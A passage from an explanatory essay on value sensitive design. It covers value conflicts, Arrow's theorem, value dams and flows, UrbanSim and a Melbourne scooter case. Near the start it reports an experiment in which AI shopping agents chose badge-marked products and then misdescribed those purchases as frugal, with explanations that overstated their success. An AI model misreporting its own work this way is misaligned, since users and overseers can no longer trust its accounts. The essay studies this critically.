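| Claude Opus 4 | 6.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| Operator | 4.6 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 3.5 |

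The drop was statistically significant for every agent except Operator. The tasks with badges differed from those without, which might explain part of the drop, but the effect remained when the researchers controlled for the type of task. The badges also led to worse decisions. Agents buying headphones for Sarah, who is frugal, consistently took the first pair with a discount badge, even when comparable pairs without one cost less, and then described the purchase as frugal.

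Sometimes an agent interpreted a value sensibly and then ignored its own interpretation. Several agents set out to find a traditional café but filtered for more than four stars and took the first result. One agent might justify organic milk as innovative. A team that read only the explanations would greatly overestimate how well the agents had done.

Runs whose outcome matched the instruction took 1.8 more steps on average than runs whose outcome contradicted it. Gebreegziabher and colleagues call the effect of alignment medium to large, with an eta squared of 0.13, or 13 per cent of the variation in steps. But their test statistic, F(2, 424) = 6.53, implies about 3 per cent, which is small. The finding is only a correlation, so forcing an agent to take more steps might not improve its choices.

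Agents with no instruction about Sarah still favoured low prices and high ratings, and every pair of headphones they bought was in the cheapest quarter of those available. As with the browsers of 1999, anyone who had not stated a choice got the default.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be harder to distract. But the experiment gives a reason not to give an agent only a value and trust its account of the result. In van de Poel's terms, the agent then has to supply the norms and requirements itself, whereas a preference is already close to a requirement. A user or designer can write the requirement first, such as "the cheapest headphones with at least four stars", and check the purchase against it.

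Gebreegziabher and colleagues distinguish values from preferences by how abstract they are, whereas Friedman distinguished them by moral weight. They count convenience as a value, although it is often a matter of taste, and "vegan" as a preference, although they define it as avoiding animal exploitation and cruelty, which is a moral commitment for many vegans. Their results therefore concern how precisely to instruct an agent, and don't show whether agents take moral demands more seriously than tastes.

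Even a concrete instruction can leave room for a moral mistake. One agent looking for a vegan café saw the word "vegetarian" in a customer's review and inferred that the café might have vegan options. The agent would have had to check the menu if the instruction had required the café to list a dish without animal products.

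## Deciding when values conflict

Requirements drawn from different values can be impossible to meet together. A home monitor cannot send relatives a live picture of the kitchen and also leave the older woman who lives there unobserved. Van de Poel treats dealing with such conflicts as a separate step, after a team has identified and specified the values at stake. A single value can also lead to conflicting requirements, as with the fraud program that could not satisfy every measure of fairness.

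It matters whose values conflict. Friedman and colleagues note that tensions can arise within one person, between people or between groups. The woman may want both safety and privacy, and she can decide for herself how much of one to give up for the other. If she refuses a camera but her daughter insists on one, the daughter would gain peace of mind while her mother lost privacy, so the team also faces a question of justice.

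### Three home monitors

Suppose a team gives each of three monitors a score out of 10. The camera lets relatives see a fall as it happens. The motion sensors signal when nobody has moved for some time. The call button records nothing, but it works only if the woman is wearing it and can press it.

| Monitor | Safety | Privacy | Looks | Total of all three | Safety and privacy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
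| Camera | 9 | 2 | 9 | 20 | 11 |
| Motion sensors | 7 | 7 | 5 | 19 | 14 |
| Call button | 4 | 9 | 8 | 21 | 13 |

The sensors rank last if looks count as much as safety and privacy, but first if the team counts only safety and privacy, the two moral values. No other monitor scores at least 5 on both.

The team could instead give looks a smaller weight, k:

total = safety + privacy + k × looks

The sensors then score 14 + 5k and the button 13 + 8k, so the sensors win only if k is less than a third. The balance between safety and privacy matters less. If looks are left out, the sensors win whenever safety has between 40 and 71 per cent of the weight.

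These totals leave out important information. A 4 for safety might mean that the woman lies on the floor all night, while a 5 for looks might mean a beige box on the wall, and the totals don't show that the first is worse. The privacy score combines the woman's privacy with that of her visitors and carers, who may not have consented. The scores also treat the values as independent, but if she leaves the button in a drawer because she finds it ugly, its safety score should be close to zero.

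### Whether a moral value should always win

A conflict between privacy and looks differs from one between privacy and safety, because looks are normally a matter of personal preference, while the woman can claim safety and privacy as matters of welfare or rights. One answer to the question that Friedman and colleagues left open in 2006 is that moral values should take priority over preferences, so that even the smallest moral gain would outweigh any loss of what people merely like.

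The rule rightly stops small pleasures for many people from adding up to outweigh a serious harm to one, as in Scanlon's example of the technician trapped in the transmitter. But it is too strict when the moral gain is minor. Suppose a new version of the sensors kept records of the woman's movements for 29 days instead of 30, but was so ugly that she hated having it in her living room. Few people would think the extra day of privacy worth it. Her taste also has some moral protection, because she is entitled to decide what hangs on the walls of her own home.

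A more defensible rule is that preferences can count, but they cannot justify pushing someone below an acceptable level of safety or privacy.

Neither rule settles a conflict between safety and privacy, since both are moral values. A team could still put one first. Friedman and colleagues describe a notification service that Fuchs developed in 1999 for people who work together through computers. If one person wanted privacy and the others wanted to know what that person was doing, the software always put privacy first. Users of such a system know what to expect and do not have to argue their case each time. But their colleagues may be unable to reach them even when the matter is urgent.

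Strict priority also favours extreme options. A team that always put safety first would choose the camera, and one that always put privacy first would choose the button. Neither team would choose the sensors, which do fairly well on both values.

### Prices and weights

In cost–benefit analysis, economists express every gain and loss in money and compare the totals. The method gives a clear answer and forces a team to notice that money spent on one safeguard is not available for another. But the costs are usually easier to price than the values, as with the microphone switch in Tang's chapter.

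The Netherlands faced this problem after a flood in 1953 killed more than 1,800 people. Engineers drew up the Delta plan, which included closing off the Eastern Scheldt, a tidal inlet in the south-west. The economist Jan Tinbergen's analysis of the plan treated safety as impossible to price and left out damage to the inlet's ecology. It could show how much the country would pay for extra safety, but not whether that safety was worth losing the inlet's tides.

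Economists have since tried to price such things by asking people what they would pay for them. The answers depend on how the economist asks. People usually demand more money to give up a piece of countryside than they would pay to keep it. The answers also depend on income. The woman might offer only $10 to keep a camera out of her home because she has little to spare, while a richer neighbour who minded it much less might offer $500.

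Weighted scores avoid putting a price on values, but the team must still decide how much of one value to give up for another. A fixed rate is often wrong because the importance of a one-point gain can depend on the starting score. Raising the camera's privacy score from 2 to 3 may matter more than raising the button's from 9 to 10, just as people will usually pay more to make a dangerous car safer than to improve one that is already safe.

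Some people reject certain exchanges, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock calls taboo trade-offs. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that refusing to trade friends for money is part of friendship. One explanation is that people have a moral obligation to respect certain values up to some minimum, and refuse to bargain below it. On this view, designers could use weighted scores to compare designs that meet every minimum, but would rule out a camera that improves safety by reducing privacy below its minimum.

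### Why rankings are hard to combine

A team that distrusts its scores might use only the order of the monitors. The camera is best for safety, followed by the sensors and then the button, and the order for privacy is the reverse. These two rankings give no reason to prefer any of the monitors, so the sensors came first only because of the size of the scores.

Adding a third value can make matters worse. Suppose three other designs, A, B and C, have these rankings:

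| Value | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | A | B | C |
| Privacy | B | C | A |
| Ease of use | C | A | B |

A beats B on two of the three values, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. If the team follows the majority of values, it can't settle on an option, because each one loses to another.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no alternative to majority voting avoids every such difficulty. His theorem concerns two or more voters who rank three or more options. No method that uses only their rankings can meet all of these conditions:

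- It produces a complete and consistent overall ranking, whatever rankings the voters submit.
- If every voter prefers A to B, the overall ranking puts A above B.
- The order of A and B depends only on how voters rank those two, and not on whether C is available.
- No single voter always decides the result.

In 2005 the philosopher Maarten Franssen argued that Arrow's theorem also applies to engineering design, with criteria such as safety and privacy in place of voters. If so, any method of deciding must either give up one of the theorem's conditions or use more information than rankings. Strict priority gives up a condition by letting one value decide the result. Using prices or weights requires the team to compare a unit of safety with a unit of privacy, which rankings don't allow. Measuring each value precisely on its own scale does not provide that comparison either.

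Another method is to choose the design whose worst score is highest. This selects the sensors, whose lower moral score is 7, compared with 4 for the button and 2 for the camera. The team does not need an exchange rate, but it must be able to judge whether a 4 for safety is better or worse than a 2 for privacy. The method can also lead to a poor choice, since new sensors that scored 10 for safety and 6.9 for privacy would lose to the existing ones.

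Arrow's theorem rules out a general formula that would turn rankings into an acceptable answer every time, though a team can still make a sound decision about three particular monitors. A team that relies on a formula should therefore explain what it has assumed about comparing values.

### Minimum standards

Setting a minimum for each value requires less information, because the team never has to compare one value with another. It sorts designs into acceptable and unacceptable ones but doesn't fully rank them. The minimums protect people from a design that does very badly on one value and makes up for it on others.

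The result depends on where the team sets the minimum. A minimum of 5 for both safety and privacy leaves only the sensors, while a minimum of 4 would also allow the button and a minimum of 8 would leave nothing. Laws, technical codes and clear moral obligations are a better basis for the minimum than the team's own sense of what is reasonable.

Refrigerator manufacturers used minimum standards when they had to replace CFCs, coolants that damage the ozone layer. More hydrogen in a coolant shortens its life in the atmosphere but makes it more flammable. In 1987 the engineers McLinden and Didion identified a range of coolants they considered acceptable for toxicity, flammability and atmospheric lifetime. Of the main candidates for household refrigerators, only HFC134a met all three limits, and the industry initially preferred it.

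Environmental groups objected that the atmospheric limit was too lenient, because HFC134a contributes far more to global warming than flammable coolants do. Greenpeace persuaded a former East German manufacturer to use a flammable coolant, and a German certification institute approved the refrigerator as safe. Other European manufacturers then switched to propane and isobutane. The industry had defined safety as a coolant that would not burn, but now defined it as a low risk of explosion from the whole refrigerator.

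The old minimum applied to a single component, so it excluded a design that turned out to be better. Teams should therefore check what a minimum is meant to protect before they reject a design that narrowly misses it. They should also be wary of redefining a value just to escape a conflict. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson warned that people who change a moral code to avoid dilemmas always make it less demanding. The refrigerator case avoids this problem reasonably well, since the new definition still protected people from fire and explosion. A team that declared a camera private because the manual mentions the camera would be weakening the standard for privacy.

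### Redesigning to remove the conflict

*Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload* (van den Hoven, Lokhorst and van de Poel, 2012) argues that engineers have a responsibility to change the available options when values conflict. It begins with what the economist Timur Kuran calls moral overload, when every available option violates one of a person's commitments. Even a justified choice then leaves an obligation unmet, and the person may feel guilt or regret. The philosopher Ruth Marcus concluded that people also have a duty to prevent such situations by arranging things so that they can meet all their obligations.

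New technology can help when values conflict because it adds options. For example, someone may feel obliged to attend the new neighbours' house-warming party but have a baby to look after and no babysitter. A baby monitor makes it possible to do both. Another example is "smart" closed-circuit television, designed to provide security while limiting the flow of personal data.

The home-monitor team might likewise build a camera that analyses pictures on the device, deletes them and sends only an alert when someone falls. If it scored 9 for safety and 7 for privacy, it would be safer than the sensors and just as private, though still less private than the button.

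A redesign often reduces a conflict between values without removing it. By the early 1970s, environmentalists and fishermen opposed the plan to close off the Eastern Scheldt. They wanted to keep the tides and raise the dikes instead. In 1972 a group of Dutch students proposed a barrier that would stay open in normal weather and close when a storm threatened. The barrier was less safe than a permanent dam and worse for wildlife than higher dikes, but it served safety and wildlife together much better than either of those options.

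Van den Hoven and colleagues accept that innovation can also create new conflicts. Nuclear power may reduce greenhouse gas emissions, but future generations will have to live with the waste. Prenatal tests force parents to make a choice they did not have before. Engineers may also solve only the technical part of a social problem. For example, higher crop yields do little for hungry people who cannot afford the food. The new camera has a similar weakness, because a software update could allow relatives to watch live pictures again.

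Redesign also takes time, so a team that looks for conflicts early will have more options than one that discovers them just before launch. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* discusses governments that needed to trace infected people while respecting their privacy. It argues that some apparent dilemmas have creative solutions, while others result from earlier decisions, such as cuts to health budgets.

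Design teams won't be able to resolve every conflict between values. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that people repeatedly face choices in which they must sacrifice one obligation to another, and that even a careful decision leaves a moral stain. A team that faces such a choice should at least record what it gave up and tell the people who lost out.

Van de Poel recommends combining several methods. The team first rules out designs that violate clear moral obligations, then tries to invent better ones, and makes trade-offs between values only when choosing among the acceptable designs that remain. This is more convincing than any single method, because it avoids weighing values against each other in the cases where people most reasonably object to doing so.

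### Deliberation

A team can also ask the people affected to discuss the conflict and decide together. *Bringing Discourse Ethics to Value Sensitive Design* (Yetim, 2011) draws on discourse ethics, a theory associated with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The theory holds that a rule is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in a free and reasoned discussion.

Discussion lets people explain the reasons for their scores. The daughter may want the camera only because she worries about falls at night, in which case a bedside sensor might satisfy her. But discussion takes time, and confident or powerful people can dominate it. Visitors who have not yet met the woman cannot take part. If the participants still disagree and decide to vote, Arrow's theorem applies to their vote as well.

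The philosopher Ruth Chang offers a reason to let people decide even when a team has compared the designs carefully. She argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good either. Suppose the woman cannot choose between the sensors and the button. If they were equally good, a slightly longer battery life in one of them should settle the matter, but it may not. In such cases, Chang says, people can create a reason by committing to one option. The woman might decide that she is someone who would rather accept some risk than have her movements monitored.

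Philosophers dispute whether parity exists, but the practical advice is sound either way, because a team that has run out of reasons has no better claim than the woman to decide how she should live. The advice applies only to designs that are already acceptable for other people.

### Value dams and flows

Jessica Miller, Friedman and two colleagues developed another way of using people's opinions in 2007, while designing CodeCOOP, a system for employees of a large software company to share code and knowledge. Users would benefit from knowing which contributions others found useful, but the records this required could also expose what each person had been looking for.

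The researchers surveyed prospective users about possible features and company policies. They called a feature a value dam if even a small group strongly opposed it, and a value flow if a large share of people wanted it for reasons related to their values. Friedman and colleagues explain that a team first removes the dams, then emphasizes the flows among the remaining options.

In CodeCOOP, logging people's searches and queries was a dam because it threatened privacy. Rankings of posts and reports of how often people used each contribution were flows. The designers decided to count how often people used the code and to let users rank content, but not to record or report who searched for what. The two groups' wishes were more compatible than they had seemed, because the objections and the benefits mostly concerned different data. A vote on "activity tracking" as a whole would have hidden that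 difference.

Researchers have usually treated strong opposition from about 7 to 10 per cent of stakeholders as a dam. Friedman and colleagues call this a heuristic and say the right threshold is still an open question. They give no figure for flows. At a threshold of 8 per cent, eight strong objectors among 100 employees could block a feature that the other 92 liked. The rule would also have stopped the office display of the plaza if enough of the quarter who objected had done so strongly.

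Giving a minority this power makes sense when a feature threatens its privacy or safety, since the majority may lose only a convenience. But the method measures how strongly people object rather than how good their reasons are. Eight people who hate a colour scheme count as much as eight who fear that their manager will read their searches. People who learn how the rule works may also exaggerate their objections.

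A team that relies on percentages can also overlook very small groups. The 12 blind claimants, for example, made up only 1.3 per cent of the people who wanted the benefits form changed. A team should therefore ask objectors for their reasons, and should treat a serious harm as a dam even if few people report it.

Later projects used the method mainly to rule out options. Researchers studying implanted heart devices eliminated security measures that patients found objectionable. Researchers working on a phone application for parents and teenagers used the method to identify conditions under which the application should not collect data about teenagers or share it with their parents.

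### UrbanSim

The UrbanSim team faced a wider range of conflicts. It had committed itself to fairness, accountability and democracy, and it let users choose among the other values that residents held. Separating the values a project commits to from those held by the people it affects has become a standard part of the approach, and *About VSD* adds a third group, the designers' own values.

Friedman and colleagues explain that fairness meant not favouring any group, policy or means of transport. Accountability meant that people should be able to check the simulation and judge how far to trust it. Democracy meant that the program should neither favour nor exclude any set of residents' values in advance.

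UrbanSim therefore leaves users to decide whether open space matters more than room for business. They choose measurements, called indicators, from economic, environmental and social categories. Examples are the area of countryside built on each year, the degree to which poor households live apart from others, and the share of journeys made by car or public transport. Users can then compare how a new railway line and a new motorway would affect the chosen indicators.

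These commitments led to specific technical decisions. Some residents cared most about being able to walk around their neighbourhood, and simulating walking requires a more detailed map than simulating cars. A simulation without walking would have favoured drivers and left other residents' questions unanswered. The programmers also stored the results in a database so they could add a new indicator without rewriting the simulation.

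To support accountability, the team simulated the behaviour of households, businesses and property developers, because people can understand this more easily than abstract equations. It published the source code, bug reports and plans. Each time a programmer submitted a new version, a set of tests ran, and a real traffic light in the laboratory turned green if the software passed and red if it failed. The project's website showed a copy of the light.

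The team also checked the simulation against history. They ran it from 1980 to 1994, starting with 1980 data for Eugene and Springfield in Oregon, and compared the predicted distribution of jobs with the actual one. The correlation was 0.917, allowing for errors of one grid cell, or 150 metres. This is high, but some of the agreement probably reflects jobs that stayed where they were. By the mid-2000s planners had applied UrbanSim in the areas around Eugene, Honolulu, Salt Lake City and Houston. A later prototype showed residents how regional policies might affect their own households.

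This record shows that a team can turn its commitments into working software, but not that planning became more democratic. Showing that would require evidence about how residents and officials used the results. Values that are easy to count also have an advantage in such a system. A resident who cares about affordable housing can look for a figure, but one who cares about the character of a street may not find any.

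The team's own commitments can also conflict. Adding walking to the simulation made it fairer but more complicated, so fewer residents could check how it worked.

UrbanSim leaves the final decision about a railway or a motorway to the political process. That is appropriate for a planning tool, since elected officials have an authority that programmers lack. The home-monitor team can leave fewer decisions to others. It could let the woman choose the device's colour and who receives alerts, but the team itself must decide whether the device can film her visitors.

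## Checking whether a project has done what it claims

Anyone reviewing the home monitor will want to know whether the finished device works as the team says, and how the team decided whether it could film visitors. They can't learn either from a statement that the team "considered privacy". A reviewer can ask these six questions about any project.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
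| Whom did the team leave out? | A list of affected groups, an account of how the team drew it up, and a reason for not consulting any group on it |
| How did the team tell values from preferences? | The interview questions, the reasons people gave, and the standard the team used to sort them |
| Which feature serves which value? | A link from each value to a requirement, a feature and a test result |
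| What did the team give up? | The designs it rejected, and who lost something by each choice |
| Who decided? | The people who could change or stop the design, and a record of what they did |
| What happened after release? | Measurements of how users and non-users fared, and something to compare them with |

*Design Patterns for the Common Good* (2025) repeats the criticism that the approach mistakes preferences for moral values. A team can meet this criticism by answering the question about preferences. A team with only a prototype won't be able to answer the question about release, but that question matters only if the team claims to have made people better off.

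### What reviews of the field have found

Few published projects would have answers to all six questions. Winkler and Spiekermann (2018), in *Twenty years of value sensitive design*, searched four online libraries and the founders' website for papers published between 1996 and 2016. They found 229 and could read 219. Of these, 106 contained no conceptual, empirical or technical investigation, 63 only analysed values, and 33 proposed or extended methods. In the remaining 17, researchers developed a technology using all three kinds of investigation.

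The table shows how many of those 17 projects reported things a reviewer would look for.

| What the project reported | Projects (out of 17) |
|---|---|
| Technical measures to serve the values | 17 |
| Empirical methods that others could repeat | 11 |
| Possible harms and benefits | 9 |
| Participants' demographic details | 7 |
| Possible conflicts between values | 7 |
| Going back and forth between investigations | 4 |
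| A specific or repeatable way of finding stakeholders | 3 |
| A structured method for dealing with value conflicts | 1 |

The only structured method was value dams and flows, used in the CodeCOOP project. These figures count what researchers reported, which may be less than they did. A team might have identified its stakeholders carefully but left the details out of a short conference paper, in which case a reviewer could not check that work.

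About 11 of the 17 teams probably tested what they designed. This is an estimate based on the order of work that Winkler and Spiekermann give for each project, because they do not report the number. Seven teams did their empirical work last, so they could show people a design. Another four finished with technical work but reported going back and forth between steps, as the Mozilla team did when it evaluated its sidebar. The other six finished with technical work and reported no return to earlier steps, though some of them may have tested a design without calling it a separate investigation.

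In 2023 Anne Gerdes and Tove Frandsen reviewed almost three decades of the literature and concluded that researchers often neglect technical investigations. In *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Cociancig and Heuer could not confirm this for research on AI. They screened 474 studies published between 2000 and 2024 and kept 37 that applied at least one kind of investigation to an AI system without altering the approach. Of these, 34 included a conceptual investigation and 21 included all three kinds.

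That is 57 per cent, compared with 8 per cent of the papers that Winkler and Spiekermann read. Much of the difference arises because Cociancig and Heuer had already excluded papers with no investigation. If Winkler and Spiekermann had counted only the 80 papers that analysed values or completed a project, their share would have been about 21 per cent.

The remaining difference may come from a generous definition of technical work. In most of the AI studies, the technical investigation consisted of translating values into design requirements, often with little explanation of how. A study could therefore complete all three investigations without building anything. Some teams built prototypes, but several of those teams collected users' opinions and left the redesign for later. Cociancig and Heuer do not count how many studies built and tested a system, so they do not really answer Gerdes and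 Frandsen.

They counted only one of the 37 studies as reporting that it repeated any phase of the work, but they also describe several that refined prototypes after feedback, so the number seems to depend on what counts as repetition. It is clearer which values the studies covered. Autonomy appeared in 17 and privacy in 15, but none addressed universal usability, the value that would cover the blind benefit claimants. Most values came from published literature or the researchers' own ideas rather than from the people affected.

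### Whether the approach changes outcomes

The founders support their approach mainly with working examples, which they treat as proof of concept. Friedman and colleagues point to a wide range of projects, beginning with informed consent in web browsers. A working example can show that something is possible, as the Mozilla sidebar did, and that a method uncovered something the designers had missed, such as the need for minimal distraction.

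But an example cannot show what the same people would have built without value sensitive design. Skilled designers who cared about privacy might have made a similar sidebar anyway. An example also cannot show that the approach was worth the effort, since the team might have learned as much from a few extra weeks of ordinary user testing. Published examples are a biased sample, because researchers have more reason to write about projects that worked.

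A controlled comparison would deal with most of these problems. Researchers could give twenty teams the same brief, time and budget, and randomly assign half of them to use value sensitive design. Judges who did not know which teams had used it could then assess the results, as could users and indirect stakeholders. No such trial seems to exist. Winkler and Spiekermann ask experienced researchers to publish practices whose long-term effects have been evaluated, which suggests that such practices were scarce in 2018.

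*Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, by Bednar and Spiekermann, comes closest to a comparison. It tests questions drawn from ethical theories. The 71 participants, all trainee IT professionals, analysed one real and two fictitious products. They concentrated on fashionable values and values for individuals, and paid too little attention to social and environmental issues. The study compares lists of ideas from the start of a project. Nobody built the products, so the study cannot show whether a better list leads to a better system.

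A trial of the whole approach would be hard to interpret, because teams can follow it in very different ways. *Designing Value-Centered Consent Interfaces* (2024) notes that the approach leaves researchers free to choose and adapt their methods. If ten teams held workshops and ten others sent out surveys, we would learn little about either method from their average result. It would be easier to test one technique at a time, for example by checking whether teams that look for value dams release fewer features that people later reject.

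*Evaluating the efficacy and effectiveness of design methods* (Cash, 2023) offers a framework for such assessments. In medicine, a treatment has efficacy if it works under ideal conditions and effectiveness if it works in ordinary use. Similarly, a design method could work for researchers with a grant but fail in a company with a deadline.

A design can also disappoint after release even if the team used its method well. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (2021), which concerns algorithms that assign pupils to schools, warns that people may agree on the important values and still be unable to predict whether a system will uphold them in practice. Haiyi Zhu and colleagues found unexpected shortcomings in an algorithm that helped Wikipedia projects recruit editors, although the community considered it acceptable and helpful. This is better evidence than a prototype provides because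 people used the algorithm, but it lacks a comparison with one designed in another way.

### Why projects fail inside organisations

Manders-Huits and Zimmer (2009), in *Values and Pragmatic Action*, describe their own attempts to bring ethics into two working design projects. Both attempts failed.

Michael Zimmer worked with a programme in which seven car manufacturers and the US Department of Transportation were developing radio links to warn drivers of hazards. Each car would broadcast ten messages a second, which might include its location, its speed and an identifier. Anyone who collected the messages could learn where a driver had been. Zimmer talked to managers and engineers, read their technical papers and circulated his findings about surveillance.

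Some designers replied that encrypting the data was enough protection, and others dismissed the threat. The programme rejected some stronger forms of privacy protection, apparently because of cost and efficiency. Working groups cancelled their scheduled privacy workshops. Staff changes and legal concerns also made it hard for Zimmer to keep working with sympathetic designers.

Manders-Huits joined a Dutch project for sharing profiles of internet users between organisations, so that a film rental company, for example, could use what an online bookshop knew about a customer. The project had invited a group of ethicists onto the design team. They attended meetings and identified points at which the design could protect privacy, but struggled to turn ethical principles into requirements the engineers could use. Then new managers who were less committed to this work took over. When the project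 had to speed up, dropping the ethical questions seemed the easiest way to get back on schedule.

In both projects, ethicists joined while the design was still open, which gave them more options than they would have had later. But joining early did not help much when other people controlled the budget and the schedule.

Manders-Huits and Zimmer point out that the well-known successes came from university laboratories, where everyone on the team wanted to serve moral values and nobody needed to make a profit. CodeCOOP is a partial exception, but its users were a software company's own employees, so leaving out a record of their searches probably cost no sales. Websites that profit when visitors accept cookies stand to lose more money.

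These two cases, both described by people whose advice the projects rejected, cannot show how often such attempts fail. But the causes these people describe also appeared in the examples of Tang's microphone switch and Francine's experience at work.

Manders-Huits and Zimmer consider three ways a values advocate could work. An advocate who imposes decisions may provoke confrontation, and one who only points out alternatives may have only token influence. They prefer an advocate who leads by teaching the rest of the team about value choices and arguing strongly for some of them. They did not test this approach, and it might not have saved the Dutch project, because new managers could have overruled that kind of advocate too. A reviewer should therefore ask what the advocate had the power to stop. The IEEE standard partly addresses this problem by requiring managers to take part.

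Shilton (2018), in *Values and Ethics in Human-Computer Interaction*, reviews several approaches for workplaces, including advocates, toolkits and "values levers", which are activities that lead a team to talk about values as part of its ordinary work. Shilton also warns that there are no clear rules for avoiding biased design. In earlier fieldwork at a university laboratory, Shilton found that designers took privacy more seriously after testing data-collecting phone apps on themselves. A company could copy this cheaply, although a team that learns to care about privacy may still lack permission to protect it.

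Technical staff also need results they can use. According to *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework* (2023), they often cannot tell what to do with the results of a design workshop. Somebody has to translate them, and staff come to see values as a burden on top of their usual work. To address this, the framework has stakeholders and developers produce materials together for each stage of building a chatbot. This would have addressed the Dutch ethicists' difficulty with requirements, but not the change of managers.

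Much of the published guidance assumes that the people following it can act on what they find. *Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems* observes that the literature describes each kind of investigation mainly by what practitioners should aim to achieve. Public agencies face a further difficulty. Van de Wal, Dirksen and colleagues (2026) identify three limits on how far value sensitive design can justify a binding decision to deploy a government data-sharing system. Interviews with citizens can inform that decision, but an official is still accountable for it.

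### Shared scooters in Melbourne

In *Applying Value Sensitive Design to Location-Based Services* (2026), Kegalle, Salim and colleagues adapted the approach for services such as holiday lets and food delivery, which affect people in the places where customers use them. They added three guidelines: work out who shares the space, adapt interviews to local conditions, and support values in both the app and the physical surroundings. They then applied them to shared electric scooters in Melbourne. The project includes all three kinds of investigation, so a review like Cociancig and Heuer's might count it as complete.

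The researchers explain how they found their stakeholders, something only three of Winkler and Spiekermann's 17 projects did. They read earlier research, local news, policy documents and accident reports, then used three months of trip data to decide which groups to put first. Most trips began and ended within 10 metres of a footpath, and fewer near a cycle lane, so they prioritised pedestrians and cyclists. They also prioritised local councils, which regulated the service. They interviewed 23 people: six riders, six pedestrians, six cyclists, four council representatives and one employee of a scooter company.

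However, the trip records contained only the start and end of each journey, not the route, so drivers, who meet scooters on the road, may have ranked too low. The number of encounters is also a poor measure of how serious each one is. A scooter lying on the pavement may be a nuisance to most pedestrians but a danger to a blind one. Kegalle and colleagues list drivers, residents and businesses among the people affected but did not interview anyone in those roles. The riders, pedestrians and cyclists they did interview were all between 18 and 44, and the researchers do not report whether any had a disability.

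The project does less well at distinguishing values from preferences. Interviewers asked people to describe their last encounter with a scooter and how each side reacted, which is a good way to learn about real conflicts. But the results list blocked footpaths and fear of collisions alongside high prices, dirty shared helmets and a cyclist's wish for exercise. The researchers describe parking as a conflict between accessibility and efficiency, but they do not say whether a pedestrian's need to get past matters more morally than a rider's wish to park at the door.

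Most of the proposed features clearly come from the interviews. One cyclist could not tell when scooter riders were about to turn, and taking a hand off the handlebars to signal can make a scooter unstable, so the researchers propose built-in indicators. A scooter rider was stranded when the scooter shut down in a no-riding zone, so they propose a warning on the display. A reviewer could trace these proposals back to safety but could not test them, because no requirement specifies, for example, how far in advance the warning must appear.

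The researchers say little about what anyone would give up under their proposals. One of the less experienced riders used footpaths because they felt safer than the cycle lane. The researchers propose software that detects footpath riding and directs riders elsewhere, which would protect pedestrians but might send nervous riders into faster traffic. They also suggest more dedicated lanes, though these would take longer to build than the software. Detecting footpath riding may require tracking each rider more precisely, but the researchers do not discuss how this would affect privacy.

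The researchers chose the guidelines and drew up the proposals themselves, and they do not report asking participants to choose among them. The authorities had power over the service and banned shared scooters, partly because of complaints about parking. The company's employee had told the researchers that a trial of marked parking areas achieved 98 per cent compliance, with 78 per cent of riders parking correctly at the first attempt. The researchers take this as a sign that such areas can work. A reviewer would want to see the data, since the company had an interest in keeping the service and parking problems contributed to the ban.

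Kegalle and colleagues acknowledge that nobody built or tested the proposed features, yet they conclude that the case study "demonstrated the effectiveness" of their guidelines. The evidence supports the more modest claim that the guidelines led one team to ask useful questions. They also say that without the guidelines they would have missed local businesses and residents near busy parking areas. But their summary of earlier research lists both groups, and no second team carried out an ordinary stakeholder analysis for comparison.

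The researchers argue that the ban shows why an app alone is not enough. The app displayed the parking areas on a map but did not direct riders to them, and the areas were often poorly marked. This explanation is plausible, but it would take a trial to show that better directions and markings would have satisfied the public. Melbourne has banned shared scooters, so the trial would have to take place in another city, where different streets and rules might change the result.
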